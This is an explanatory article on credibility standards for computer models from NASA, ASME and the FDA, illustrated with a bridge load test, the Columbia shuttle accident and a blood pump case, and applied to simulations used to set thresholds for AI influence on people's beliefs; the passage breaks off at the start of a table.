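# Credibility standards for engineering and regulatory models, applied to social simulations of AI influence

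## What model credibility means and why it depends on the decision

Model credibility is justified trust in a model's results for one stated use. The term is used in engineering and regulation, where people base decisions on computer models when the real thing is hard to test, such as a spacecraft part in flight or an implant that might crack after years in the body. A model is a simplified representation of a real system, and a simulation runs the model to imitate the system's behaviour. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) explains in its teaching material *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) that all models rest on approximations, take in imperfect data and carry numerical errors. VVUQ stands for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. An organisation that wants to act on a model's results therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough.

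Several US agencies have written rules for that decision. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) goes back partly to the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on models of medical devices and draft guidance on AI models in drug regulation, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has guidance on the models behind environmental rules. These documents differ widely in detail, but they share the idea that the evidence a model needs depends on which decision it informs and what happens if that decision is wrong. It applies equally to simulations of people, including those of how AI systems change what people believe and do.

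### A bridge model and its uses

A small concrete bridge crosses Foster's Creek at the Naval Weapons Facility in Charleston, South Carolina. Builders had strengthened it in 1969 for a missile carrier, and by 2005 the facility wanted to send vehicles with heavier axles across it, including a transporter carrying an Abrams tank. Schulz, Commander and colleagues tested whether the bridge could carry them and reported the results in *Load Test and Load Rating Report for Bridge 305 over Foster’s Creek* (2007). They attached 56 strain gauges to the beams and drove a dump truck of about 67,000 pounds (30 tonnes) across along three paths. They used the readings to adjust a finite element model, which divides a structure into small pieces and computes how each one deforms. According to the adjusted model, the bridge could carry the transporter and a heavy container handler. On the second day of testing,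 the engineers drove both vehicles across with the gauges recording, then revised the model again and used it to compute load ratings, a measure of what a bridge may carry.

Verification is checking that the software does what the model's design says. Validation is comparing the model's results with data from the real system or a similar one. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, an FDA presentation, Pathmanathan (2024) describes verification and validation as two questions: did the developers implement the model correctly, and does it represent the real world accurately? The Foster's Creek engineers were particularly concerned about the joints between the parallel beams, because those joints pass part of a wheel's load sideways to the neighbouring beams. Verification could show that the program solves its equations correctly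 for whatever joint stiffness the engineers enter, but only validation, with gauges on several beams at once, could show whether the real joints behave as the model assumes.

The gauge readings are the referent, the real-world data or system against which engineers compare a model. NASA also accepts a similar system or a more detailed model as a referent, but then it matters how close the resemblance is. Schulz and colleagues put gauges on two of the bridge's fourteen spans, mainly because those two were easy to reach. The evidence for the other twelve comes from these similar spans, so it holds only as far as the engineers were right that all the spans had the same length and roughly the same condition.

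Validation also differs from calibration, which adjusts a model's parameters until its results agree better with the referent. The model's agreement with the dump truck readings was weak evidence because the engineers had tuned it to match them. The heavy vehicle measurements provided a real test because they had played no part in the tuning. The engineers then used those measurements to revise the model and get the best available ratings, so the final version's good fit to the heavy vehicles is partly a result of calibration too. For any reported match, a reviewer therefore has to ask which data the modellers had already seen.

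A model's domain of validation is the range of conditions in which it has compared favourably with data. After the first day at Foster's Creek, that domain covered one truck, at one weight, on three paths. The tank transporter was outside it, so the prediction that the bridge would hold was an extrapolation. The software doesn't mark this boundary, and an engineer can enter a heavier vehicle and get a strain figure that looks like the others. Engineers use the term "applicability" for how relevant the validation evidence is to the intended use. ASME's slides on validation give the example of a traffic model meant to inform road building, which a city should check against data from rush hour rather than a quiet Sunday morning.

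Now suppose that someone had asked, at the end of that first day, whether the bridge model was valid. Imagine a planner who wants a rough sketch of possible routes for heavy equipment, to choose which bridges deserve a proper survey. For her the model was good enough, and arguably better than she needed, since a wrong answer would have cost a wasted survey or a missed route. An engineer who has to sign a certificate that tank transporters may cross every day needs much more. He needs measurements under vehicles of that weight and some assurance about the spans without gauges. The software, the parameters and the data are identical in the two cases, yet the model is adequate for the sketch and inadequate for the certificate. "Is the model valid?" has no answer until somebody adds "for what?", and NASA builds the addition into its definition, under which validation measures how accurately a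 model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". (Some critics go further and deny that anyone can validate a model of an open system, such as a river basin, in any final sense.)

The usual way to add the missing part is to write a context of use, a statement of what the model is used for in a given decision and what other evidence is used with it. The context of use addresses a question about the world, and Pathmanathan warns against making that question too broad. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, while asking whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is narrow enough. For the bridge certificate, a context of use might read: "The model will estimate peak strain in every beam under the tank transporter, and the engineer will combine these estimates with measured strains from two spans and a visual inspection to decide whether to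 permit regular crossings." This statement gives a reviewer something to check because it names the vehicle, the quantity and the other evidence.

### Accuracy and credibility

Accuracy is how close a model's value is to the true value, and it does not depend on how the model is used. ASME's teaching material accordingly lists the accuracy of a result separately from its credibility and applicability to the issue at hand.

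An invented example shows how a model can be equally accurate for two decisions but adequate for only one. Suppose repeated tests have shown that the true strain in a beam exceeds the computed strain by at most 5%, and that the strain must stay below a fixed safety limit. For a delivery van, the model gives a strain of 80% of the limit. The true figure is then at most 80 × 1.05 = 84%, and the engineer can approve the crossing. For a loaded crane, the model gives 97%, and the true figure could be as high as 97 × 1.05 = 101.85%, so the model cannot support approval. Even a model with a 20% error would be adequate for a vehicle with a computed strain of half the limit. Pathmanathan therefore includes the comparison between predictions and safety thresholds among the factors to consider when judging a model's adequacy.

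People can also trust a model without good reason. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a review of simulations used in policy-making, collects six definitions of credibility from the modelling literature, and most of them call a model credible if decision-makers accept its results as correct or are willing to act on them. NASA's definition, "the quality to elicit belief or trust" in results, also doesn't require that trust to be justified. Under these definitions, a bad model with a persuasive presenter would count as credible. The definition used here therefore includes the word "justified". The FDA takes a similar approach in its draft on drug regulation, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which defines credibility as trust that somebody has established by collecting evidence for a particular context of use.

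This literature calls accepting an unsuitable model the model user's risk and rejecting a suitable one the model builder's risk. *[In]Credible Models* illustrates the user's risk with a fishery model case from Edmonds and Aodha (2019). Officials wrongly judged the model credible, its inflated estimates of how fast cod reproduce led to over-fishing, and the North Atlantic cod population nearly collapsed. The builder's risk is harder to see, since nobody records the decisions that a neglected model would have improved. Some organisations, especially military ones, manage both risks through accreditation, a formal decision that a model may be used for a specific purpose. Using the model for another purpose requires a new decision.

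### Influence and consequence

To match evidence to a decision, an organisation needs a way to describe the decision, and the standards mostly use two properties. Model influence is how much the decision rests on the model rather than on other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong. Together they give the model risk, which NASA calls criticality.

The FDA's draft gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model's influence is high because its output alone would determine who goes home. The consequence of an error is also high because a participant wrongly sent home might have the reaction far from proper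 treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high. In the second example, an AI system checks images of vials of an injectable drug for the correct volume. The FDA again rates the consequence as high, because wrong volumes could lead to medication errors. But staff also measure the volume directly in a sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

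In the FDA's account, decision consequence is what follows from a wrong answer to the question, however anyone reached that answer, so a developer cannot lower it by building a better model. The model's influence can change, and the vial manufacturer lowered it with a measuring routine that involves no AI. Influence also fell at Foster's Creek. Before the tank transporter first crossed the bridge, the case for allowing it relied heavily on the model. After several crossings monitored by 56 gauges, the engineers had direct measurements and relied less on the model.

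Model risk then determines how rigorous the evidence should be. Reviewers usually grade separate aspects of that evidence, called credibility factors, such as data quality or validation. Separate grades are useful because strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another, as when a model has flawless code but was compared with the wrong kind of truck.

### Simulated people and AI influence thresholds

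Some models represent people rather than physical parts like the beams in the bridge model. An agent-based model simulates many individual agents who follow rules and interact, producing group outcomes. A modeller studying rumours might write a rule that an agent repeats a claim after hearing it from two acquaintances, then run the model with ten thousand agents and count how many repeat it. In an LLM-simulated population, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) produces the agents' answers or actions. The researcher describes a person in the prompt, say a 50-year-old nurse who votes irregularly, and asks for that person's reply to a survey question or to another agent's message. This saves the researcher from writing rules of behaviour but makes the model harder to check. A reviewer can test whether the code follows the rumour rule, but there is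 no written rule for how the simulated nurse should respond. Verification can therefore check little, and the model's credibility depends almost entirely on validation.

An AI influence threshold is a stated level of an AI system's effect on beliefs or behaviour at which extra safeguards or limits apply. Such a threshold needs a measured quantity, a population, a level and a consequence. A hypothetical threshold might require a developer to restrict a system before release if a conversation with it moves the average adult's view on a political question by more than ten points on a hundred-point scale. Developers' safety frameworks and EU rules contain related provisions, though often without a number. Experiments with human volunteers are the obvious way to obtain the number, but they are slow, and researchers cannot ethically expose a whole population to harmful influence to measure it.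 Simulation is therefore attractive, much as it is for engineers who have to judge safety in accidents they cannot stage.

A simulation could help apply such a threshold or help set it, and these are different contexts of use. A developer could test a system by having it talk to simulated people and measuring how far their stated views move. For that purpose, the simulated people must react to persuasion as real people do. A regulator could set the threshold by varying the strength of individual persuasion in a simulation and looking for the point at which, say, the result of a close election changes. That requires realistic individuals and realistic contact between them over months, with rival messages in circulation. A good match with one-off persuasion experiments would be relevant evidence for the developer's use but would leave most of the regulator's use unsupported.

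For simulations of AI influence, the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of an error also vary. If a developer uses simulated people to choose which systems to study with volunteers, the volunteers still supply the main evidence, although a system that the simulation wrongly passes over may never reach them. If the simulation alone clears a system for release, its influence on the decision is as high as that of the FDA's patient-sorting model, and an error could expose millions of users to manipulation. The opposite error would restrict a harmless system. The domain of validation is probably the hardest part. A threshold for dangerous influence may well be higher than the effects that researchers have measured in volunteers. The bridge model had the same problem on the first evening, when the engineers had data from dump trucks and a question about a tank. At Foster's Creek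 they could drive the tank across the next day and look at the gauges. It remains to be settled what evidence a simulation of AI influence would need before a threshold could be based on it.

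## NASA's standard for models and simulations

NASA often has to rely on a model before anyone can test the real system. Makers of commercial aircraft can reduce the risk of relying on a model with hours of test flights in normal operating conditions, but many NASA missions use a one-of-a-kind spacecraft that engineers cannot test-fly. In the handbook that accompanies its standard, NASA (2026) writes that its engineering depends on models more than is typical in other industries. Its rules for models date from an accident in which engineers used a model far outside its domain of validation.

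### The Columbia accident

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to try to work out whether the foam had damaged the heat shield. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, describes the program's history. Engineers wrote Crater during the Apollo programme to estimate the depth of micrometeoroid craters, and between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the shuttle.

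The engineers estimated that the foam was 400 times larger than the inputs for which Crater had been validated. The analyst had formal training in the program but had used it only twice before. Crater predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the thickness of a tile. The engineers discounted this result because tests with small projectiles had shown that Crater overestimates depth, and because the program ignored the denser lower layer of each tile, which would resist more. They concluded that the debris had not gone through the shuttle's skin. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through a breach in the leading edge of the wing. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

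The first of the two reasons had the same flaw as the calculation, because the engineers were again extrapolating. Crater's tendency to overestimate had been found with small projectiles, and nobody knew whether it held for an object 400 times larger.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the analysis was "well outside Crater's test database" and that the analyst was inexperienced with the program. Heat shield specialists had taken no active part in interpreting the results. Engineers had assessed the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge mostly by judgement and experience. Nobody had presented the assumptions and their uncertainties in full to the teams managing the mission. The board recommended that NASA build physics-based models of debris damage and use them to set damage thresholds that would trigger action, such as inspecting and repairing the shuttle in orbit. These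 thresholds would depend on a model in much the same way as an AI influence threshold that a regulator derives from a simulation.

### From the accident to revision B

NASA's Administrator then appointed a group, known as the Diaz Team, to find the lessons that applied to the whole agency. Its January 2004 report called for a standard for developing, documenting and operating models. A second group reviewed NASA's preparations for resuming shuttle flights and reported in July 2005 that the agency had spent tens of millions of dollars on models without a formal development plan or thorough outside review. In 2006 the Chief Engineer added the aim of creating a standard method for assessing the credibility of results that managers use in critical decisions. NASA issued an interim standard that December and the first permanent version in July 2008.

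According to Blattnig and colleagues, the standard's writers decided to regulate mainly what modellers report to decision-makers and largely left the methods to specialists. NASA's models cover subjects as different as airflow and radiation, and no single document could prescribe good technique for all of them. Of the 49 requirements in the 2008 version, 33 began with the words "shall document". Twelve of those did not require the activity to be documented to take place, so a team could comply by recording that it had not done it.

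NASA restructured the standard in 2016 and revised it heavily in March 2024 as revision B, which has 43 requirements. Teams must now verify and validate their models, keep a list of known defects until they are closed, and assess the risks of using the results. Several requirements address what went wrong with Crater. A team that uses a model outside its permitted uses or its domain of validation must attach a warning that names the limit, how far it was exceeded and the likely effect on the results. The team must also describe the uncertainty or state that no estimate is available, and report the qualifications of the people who ran the model. Under these rules, managers in 2003 would have received Crater's result with a notice that the foam was 400 times too large and a note on the analyst's experience. It is impossible to know whether they would have acted differently.

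### The criticality matrix

NASA asks each project to record how critical its use of a model is. Appendix D of the standard offers a matrix for determining this, which combines five levels of influence with five levels of consequence.

| Influence of the model | I: Negligible consequence | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
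| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model's influence level depends on what other evidence exists. Its influence is controlling if there are no data on the real system, no data on a similar system and no other model. It is significant if there are ample test data on similar systems, or credible results from another model, but no data on the real system. It is moderate when a project has, for example, limited data on the real system and ample data on similar ones. It is minor if there are some test data on the real system, and negligible if those data are ample. NASA counts only measurements and other models as evidence, so an expert's confidence does not lower a model's influence, and the engineers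 who overruled Crater on judgement would not have reduced its level.

NASA describes consequence separately for people, hardware, schedules, cost and mission success. Minor harm to people means an injury that needs first aid, while death or permanent disability is catastrophic. NASA suggests that each programme set its own boundaries for cost, such as counting a loss of more than 5% of the budget as moderate, more than 10% as significant and more than 15% as catastrophic.

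Models in red cells are clear candidates for following the whole standard. For yellow cells, the programme's managers decide with the Technical Authority, an official whose funding does not come from the programme. There is no strong reason to apply the standard to models in green cells, though a team may still choose to. The colours alone do not make compliance mandatory. NASA explains in its handbook that the standard is "applicable" to every model only in the sense of being relevant, and that a project must comply when a directive for its programme or office cites the standard. NASA highly recommends compliance for models used in critical decisions.

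The column for catastrophic consequences contains no green cell. Even a model with negligible influence, consulted alongside ample measurements of the real system, is rated yellow if an error in the decision could kill someone. In the 2008 version, Blattnig and colleagues show negligible influence as green whatever the consequence. The newer matrix requires managers to at least consider the case, so a team can no longer exempt a model from scrutiny in a life-or-death decision by arguing that it has little influence.

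The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that risk matrices can rank risks wrongly. A matrix treats every case within a category alike, so a case near the top of one category can be worse than one near the bottom of the next. Two invented projects show how this could happen with NASA's matrix and its suggested cost boundaries. In the first, a model is the only evidence for a decision that could waste 6% of the budget. Its influence is controlling and the consequence is moderate, so the cell is red. In the second, a model has moderate influence on a decision that could waste 14% of the budget, a significant consequence, so the cell is yellow. Suppose other evidence would catch an error in the second model half the time, and nothing would catch one in the first. An error would then cost the first project 6% of its budget and the second an average of 7% (14% × 0.5), so the yellow model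 carries the larger risk if the two are equally likely to be wrong.

NASA's approach partly answers this objection. The matrix sorts models by how much scrutiny they need, and managers do not have to use it to rank dangers against each other. They can redraw its categories and apply the full standard to a model in a yellow cell. Criticality is also only one of eleven items that NASA lists for the later risk assessment, along with known defects, uncertainty and reviewers' findings. This answer works if managers use their discretion, but a project short of time could easily treat yellow as an exemption, and then the ranking error would determine which models get checked.

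The reply does not address the top category, which has no upper limit, so one permanent disability and ten thousand deaths fall into the same column. That may be tolerable for a spacecraft with a small crew, but it would be a serious weakness for harms that can reach a whole population, as harms from AI influence might. The matrix seems best suited to a first sorting, with cases near a boundary or at the extreme end examined individually.

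### Eleven factors and five levels

The team grades the evidence after developing the model and again after using it. Earlier versions of the standard had one combined assessment. In revision B, NASA split it into a capability assessment, which the team completes by the time it releases the model, and a results assessment for each use, because some teams only build models and others only run them. The capability assessment has five factors and the results assessment has six. Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4, where 0 always means insufficient evidence. The table summarizes levels 1 and 4.

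| Factor | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Data pedigree (origin and quality of the data used to build the model) | Some data traceable to informal documents; sources of all significant data known | All data traceable to the real system, with acceptable accuracy and uncertainty |
| Verification | Informal checks with some evidence of success | Reliable checks of the entire model; all errors within requirements |
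| Validation | Sound concept | Full agreement with the real system |
| Development technical review | Favourable informal review by insiders | Favourable independent review, with the reviewers also reproducing the outcomes |
| Development process and product management | Informally documented roles and requirements | Measurements and user feedback lead to improvements |
| **Results** | | |
| Use assessment (fit between this use and permitted or earlier uses) | Matching type and purpose, but a first use or one very unlike earlier uses | Within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
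| Input pedigree (origin and quality of the data entered for this run) | As for data pedigree | As for data pedigree |
| Uncertainty characterisation | Sources of input uncertainty identified and described in words | Statistical analysis of all outputs, covering every known source of uncertainty |
| Results robustness (how far results change when inputs change) | Estimate by analogy with similar problems | Measured effects for most parameters and many combinations of them |
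| Use and analysis technical review | Favourable informal review by insiders | Favourable independent review, with the reviewers also reproducing the outcomes |
| Use process and product management | Informally documented roles and requirements | Measurements and user feedback lead to improvements |

For results robustness, a team earns level 2 by measuring the effects of a few parameters, which NASA defines as fewer than 20% of them. Level 3 requires measuring the effects of many parameters (20% to 50%), and level 4 requires most, including all of the most sensitive ones. For technical reviews, a formal internal review earns level 2 and an independent one earns level 3. NASA does not require reviews, but a team without one must report a zero for that factor.

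ASME's medical device standard adapts several of NASA's concepts but has its own list of factors. Validation is central to both standards. NASA defines its levels by which system supplies the comparison data, how much of the operating range the comparisons cover, and which outputs agree.

| Validation level | Source of comparison data | Coverage of the real system's operating range | Outputs that agree |
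|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment | Complete | All |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | Significant | All important ones |
| 2 | A representative system | Comparison points lie within the range | At least some important ones |
| 1 | None needed. Instead, the team must state and understand the problem clearly, and the model's concept, requirements and specifications must be right and adequate for it | None needed | None needed |
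| 0 | Insufficient evidence | | |

At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed model can replace the measurements if it meets the conditions for the same level. NASA points out in its handbook that a mission with a single spacecraft can reach at most level 3 before its first flight, because the real system has never been in its real environment. A developer who wants to know how a new AI system would influence people after release faces a similar limit.

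Under NASA's standard, a factor reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. After the first day of testing at the Foster's Creek bridge, for example, the engineers had measurements from the real bridge in its real surroundings, which meets the level 4 condition for the source of the data. But all the readings came from a single truck, so the model would get level 2 at most. A strict reviewer might refuse even that, because the engineers had tuned the model to the same readings.

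NASA also requires conceptual validation, a check that the model's design represents the real system well enough for the intended use, before any comparison with data. A model that fails this check cannot get more than level 0 for validation, however well its outputs match. Crater illustrates the need for this order. The program left out the denser lower layer of the tile, but it could still give usable estimates for small objects, which probably did not penetrate far enough for that layer to matter much. For a large piece of foam the omission mattered, as the engineers themselves recognised. A good fit to small projectiles was therefore weak evidence that the design suited the new question. The rule is hard to meet for LLM-simulated populations, since nobody has written down a design for how the simulated people form their answers.

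NASA explains that the factors are largely independent and advises against combining their levels into one score or even comparing them. The levels also only give a ranking, with no guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4, so an average has no clear meaning. For example, a model with level 3 on all five capability factors has the same average as one with 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3, where the zero is for validation, yet nobody has established that the second model resembles the real world. The 2008 version was more open to combining levels. Blattnig and colleagues report that it required projects to justify weights for the subfactors and to include them in reports to decision-makers. Under revision B, NASA prescribes no minimum levels. Each project sets its own minimum for each factor, and the report to decision-makers shows any shortfall factor by factor.

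### Process and predictive accuracy

The eleven factors seem to grade orderly work more than correct predictions. Four concern reviews and management, and two largely concern records of where the data came from. Even the validation levels set no numerical standard for accuracy, and the project writes its own criteria for a favourable comparison. At a minimum, NASA requires the uncertainty range around the model's average result to overlap the range around the measured average. Wide ranges overlap easily. If a simulation predicts that a chatbot moves opinions by 10 points, give or take 9, and an experiment finds 2 points, give or take 1, the ranges of 1 to 19 and 1 to 3 overlap, although the prediction is five times the measured effect.

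NASA's standard covers every kind of model, so it cannot set a single accuracy threshold, because the accuracy a decision needs depends on how close the result is to a safety limit. NASA instead requires each project to set its own criteria for validation and uncertainty, and decision-makers receive the uncertainty alongside the grades. NASA also advises against combining the factors, so good management cannot make up for missing validation. In the handbook, NASA states that there is no correlation between complying with the requirements and reaching particular levels, so a team could meet every requirement and still have to report zero on every factor. For a spacecraft that has never flown, evidence about process may also be most of the evidence available.

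These answers are more convincing for physical models than for social ones. An engineer who models heat flow starts from well-tested equations, so careful checks showing that the program solves them correctly are some evidence for its predictions. A modeller of political persuasion has no equations that are as well tested. Flawless documentation and management would show only that the team implemented its assumptions correctly, and the assumptions are the doubtful part. For social simulations, the validation and uncertainty factors deserve far more attention than the other nine.

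Data could show whether higher grades go with better predictions. Blattnig and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet used the original credibility scale in practice. They passed on recommendations that NASA collect information on how projects use the scale and build a database showing why, and by how much, models had been wrong before engineers tuned them. Comparing those errors with the models' grades would directly test the criticism.

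Validation can also fail because the comparison data are wrong. NASA considers a faulty model that agrees with faulty measurements the most dangerous case, because the match gives no one a reason to look for the error. It wants teams to check the measurements as rigorously as the model, and to keep the people doing the two checks from sharing results before the comparison. A faulty social simulation could match faulty data if people misreport their views in a survey and the simulated people reproduce the misreported answers.

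### AI models in the 2026 handbook

NASA approved the current handbook on 3 February 2026, and it includes guidance on AI models. Whether the standard applies depends on what the AI system does. NASA expects it to apply in most cases where AI is the model or plays a significant part in producing the model's results, that is, where the AI predicts how a real system will respond. For example, engineers may train a machine-learning program on the outputs of a slow, detailed simulation to give similar answers quickly. Such a program inherits the assumptions and limits of the original simulation and adds some of its own. If it supports a critical decision, it must undergo the same credibility and risk assessments as any other model.

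For AI models, NASA considers the choice and preparation of data perhaps the most significant evidence of credibility. It suggests that teams show they had enough training data to fit every parameter with the necessary confidence, and that the data covered both normal and abnormal conditions. It also suggests checking for coincidental patterns the model may have learned, checking whether the data were so clean that the model cannot handle noisy real inputs, and testing the model on data not used in training.

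Most of this evaluation is impossible when the training data are undisclosed. NASA warns that users often cannot examine a commercial model in detail, and that open models frequently come with public weights (the numbers that training produces) but without the data behind them. The handbook describes evaluation in these cases as difficult or impossible. Under the standard, even level 1 for data pedigree requires that the sources of all significant data are known. If a developer keeps the sources of its training data secret, then on a strict reading the model gets level 0, and no documentation by the model's user can raise it. The secrecy also weakens validation, because a reviewer cannot rule out that the comparison data were in the training set, in which case an apparently successful prediction might be recall.

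NASA considers the standard less applicable to generative AI that only supports the work around a model, such as a chatbot that helps with documents or a program that transcribes meetings. For these uses, it recommends evaluation criteria from the AI field. It makes an exception for notes whose detailed accuracy is critical, such as records of validation tests. In a later passage on commercial tools that train on their users' inputs, NASA describes generative AI tools more broadly as outside the handbook's scope.

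An LLM-simulated population does not fit neatly into this division. The broader remark would exclude it as a generative AI tool, but its job is to predict how real people would respond, and NASA gives that job as the reason for applying the standard. The case for applying the standard is stronger because it follows from this stated reason, whereas the exclusion seems intended for office assistants. Applying it is a heavy burden, since a team must grade the commercial language model as well as the simulation built on it. NASA cautions that teams using third-party software sometimes neglect to grade that software.

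## The ASME medical device standard and the FDA's use of it

NASA lets each project choose the minimum level it will accept for each credibility factor. In 2018, ASME published V&V 40, a standard for models of medical devices that links this choice to model risk. A manufacturer first rates how risky it would be to rely on the model, then sets a goal for each factor before collecting the evidence. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, a peer-reviewed account, describes the standard as a guide to how rigorous verification and validation need to be for a given context of use. The standard does not explain how to carry out these activities, which ASME covers elsewhere.

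According to *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021), ASME set up the committee behind V&V 40 in 2010, and in late 2015 and 2016 the US Congress and the European Parliament urged the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to adopt computer-based assessment. The FDA now recognises V&V 40 and based its own 2023 guidance on it.

### From a question to a risk level

The manufacturer first states the question of interest, which is the specific question or decision the model will help to settle. It then defines the context of use, which includes the other evidence that will be used alongside the model. For a medical device, that evidence is typically bench tests (laboratory tests of the device outside any body), animal studies or clinical data.

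ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) works through the whole process for a tibial tray, a metal plate that a surgeon fixes to the top of the shin bone in a knee replacement. Manufacturers make these trays in several sizes, and testing each size under repeated loading is slow. In the example, the model identifies the worst-case size for fatigue testing, and a physical test then shows whether that tray is strong enough. The test limits the model's influence, but if the model picks the wrong size, the tested tray can pass while a weaker one reaches patients untested.

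The manufacturer then rates model influence and decision consequence and reads the model risk off a map. Goodin and Taskin (2026), in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*, use this version:

| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two properties count equally. A model that is the only basis for a trivial decision scores 3, and so does a model that plays a small part in a decision that could kill a patient. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider both the likelihood and the severity of harm when they rate the consequence. This gives them some room to separate such cases before they use the map, but an optimistic estimate of likelihood can also lower the score.

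### Thirteen factors and a goal for each

V&V 40 has thirteen credibility factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists under verification, validation and applicability. The right-hand column below explains each factor in plain words.

| Activity | Credibility factor | Matter to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification:** code | Software quality assurance | Reliability of the software and control over its versions and defects |
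| | Numerical code verification | Agreement with problems whose exact answers are known |
| **Verification:** calculation | Discretisation error | Error from dividing space and time into finite steps |
| | Numerical solver error | Error left when the program stops refining its answer |
| | Use error | Mistakes by the person running the model |
| **Validation:** model | Model form | Suitability of the equations and simplifications |
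| | Model inputs | Quality of the values entered, and the effect of their uncertainty |
| **Validation:** comparator | Test samples | Number and characterisation of the specimens tested |
| | Test conditions | Range and control of the conditions in the test |
| **Validation:** assessment | Equivalency of input parameters | Match between the inputs of the model and those of the test |
| | Output comparison | Agreement between results, and rigour of the comparison |
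| **Applicability** | Relevance of the quantities of interest | Match between the outputs validated and those the decision needs |
| | Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use | Closeness of the test conditions to the conditions of the decision |

Numerical code verification shows how demanding a single factor can be. As Viceconti and colleagues explain, the strictest method is to solve a problem with a known answer on finer and finer meshes and check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. If theory predicts that halving the mesh spacing cuts the error to a quarter, errors of 8%, 2% and 0.5% would match the prediction. Errors of 8%, 4% and 2% also shrink, but too slowly, so the code probably contains a mistake. Calculation verification is harder to settle because the real problem has no known exact answer, so engineers can only estimate the error from how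 the result changes as the mesh gets finer.

Each factor has its own scale, which ASME calls a gradation. Slides by the committee that wrote the standard, ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, contain an early scale for the rigour of the output comparison, running from the lightest activity to the most demanding:

1. a visual comparison of the two sets of results;
2. a measurement of the differences between paired results;
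3. a comparison that includes the uncertainty of the test, the model or both;
4. a comparison that includes the uncertainty of both, along with the error of the comparison itself.

Suppose a model predicts blood damage of 0.9 on a scale where 1.0 is the acceptable limit, and a laboratory test gives 0.8. At the first level, an engineer sees two points close together on a chart. At the second, she reports a difference of 0.1. At the third, five repeats of the test range from 0.6 to 1.0. At the fourth, she also traces the uncertainty in the model's inputs through to its output and finds that the prediction could be from 0.6 to 1.2. The pump and the model are unchanged, but the result that looked safe now includes values above the limit.

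Manufacturers choose the target level according to the model risk. Pathmanathan gives the example of the number of test samples, which has three levels: a single sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. Medium risk could justify the middle level. When asked at the FDA's 2024 webinar about a risk between medium and high, Pathmanathan suggested the highest level by default, but said a manufacturer could try to justify any level. Finn Donaldson, an FDA reviewer, said that some factors would end up above the overall risk level and some below it, which the agency accepts.

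Because of this flexibility, two competent manufacturers could set different goals for the same model. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist on the panel, acknowledged that the justification is "somewhat subjective sometimes" and that even V&V 40 has no method for quantifying a model's final credibility. Setting the goals in advance still helps, because a manufacturer that has committed to a statistically relevant number of samples cannot quietly decide after seeing the results that three were enough.

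For some factors, reviewers can replace judgement with a calculation. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* examines a model of fluid flowing through a narrow channel, used to determine whether the stress on the fluid is low enough to avoid damaging red blood cells. It proposes comparing the gap between the model's prediction and the experiment with the gap between the prediction and the damage threshold. An error that is harmless when the prediction is far from the threshold can change the conclusion when it is close. The FDA later published a tool that follows the same principle, *A “Threshold-based” Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2025). The tool works only where the safety threshold can be clearly defined, so it would suit an AI influence threshold with a stated number but not one worded as "significant manipulation".

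### A blood pump in two contexts of use

Pumps that support or replace the heart can tear red blood cells, which then leak haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Doctors call this haemolysis. Engineers predict it with computational fluid dynamics, a method that divides the space inside the pump into small cells and computes the flow in each. They then convert the flow into blood damage, often with an empirical formula:

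ΔHgb / Hgb = A × τ^β × t^α

The left side is the fraction of haemoglobin that escapes in one pass through the pump. On the right, τ is the shear stress (the force per unit area between layers of blood sliding past each other) and t is the time the blood spends under it. Engineers obtain A, β and α by fitting experiments, and Goodin and Taskin note that published values vary. Accurate stresses are important because the equation raises τ to the power β. If β were 2, a model that overestimated the stress by 20% would overestimate the damage by 44%, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

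Goodin and Taskin summarise a case study that applies V&V 40 to a centrifugal pump designed for FDA research. The pump runs at 2 to 6 litres a minute and 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute, and the question of interest is whether the blood damage it causes is acceptable for the intended use. The study's results are hypothetical and only illustrate the method.

In the first context of use, the pump takes over from the heart during bypass surgery. The model predicts which two combinations of flow and speed are likely to damage blood most, and engineers then measure the damage in the laboratory at both, and at a third condition with low flow. In the second, the pump is a ventricular assist device, which helps a failing heart move blood. Here the engineers also use the model to predict damage at two more extreme operating conditions, where they have no laboratory data.

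| | Bypass surgery | Ventricular assist device |
|---|---|---|
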